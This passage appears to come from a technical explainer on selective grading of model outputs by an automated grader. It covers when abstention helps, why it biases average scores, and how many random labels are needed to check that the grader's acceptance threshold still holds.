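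Selective grading is a poor choice if the team only wants an average score. Suppose the grader gives verdicts on 5,000 of 10,000 outputs, 10% of those verdicts are wrong, and people label the other 5,000 outputs. If the errors all go the same way, the score will be off by 5 points. If the people had instead labelled 5,000 randomly chosen outputs, they would have estimated the score to within about 1.4 points without the grader. Abstention makes more sense when each verdict matters, for example when a team decides which outputs to ship.

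To check whether the threshold still works, the team also needs to label a random sample of accepted verdicts, because the labels people give to abstained outputs cover only cases where the grader was unsure. This takes fewer labels than a fresh-label test of specificity, since every accepted verdict counts towards the error rate, whether or not the output was correct. By the same sample-size formula, about 86 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate among accepted verdicts from 10% to 20%, roughly the increase seen when the RewardBench thresholds were applied to harder benchmarks.
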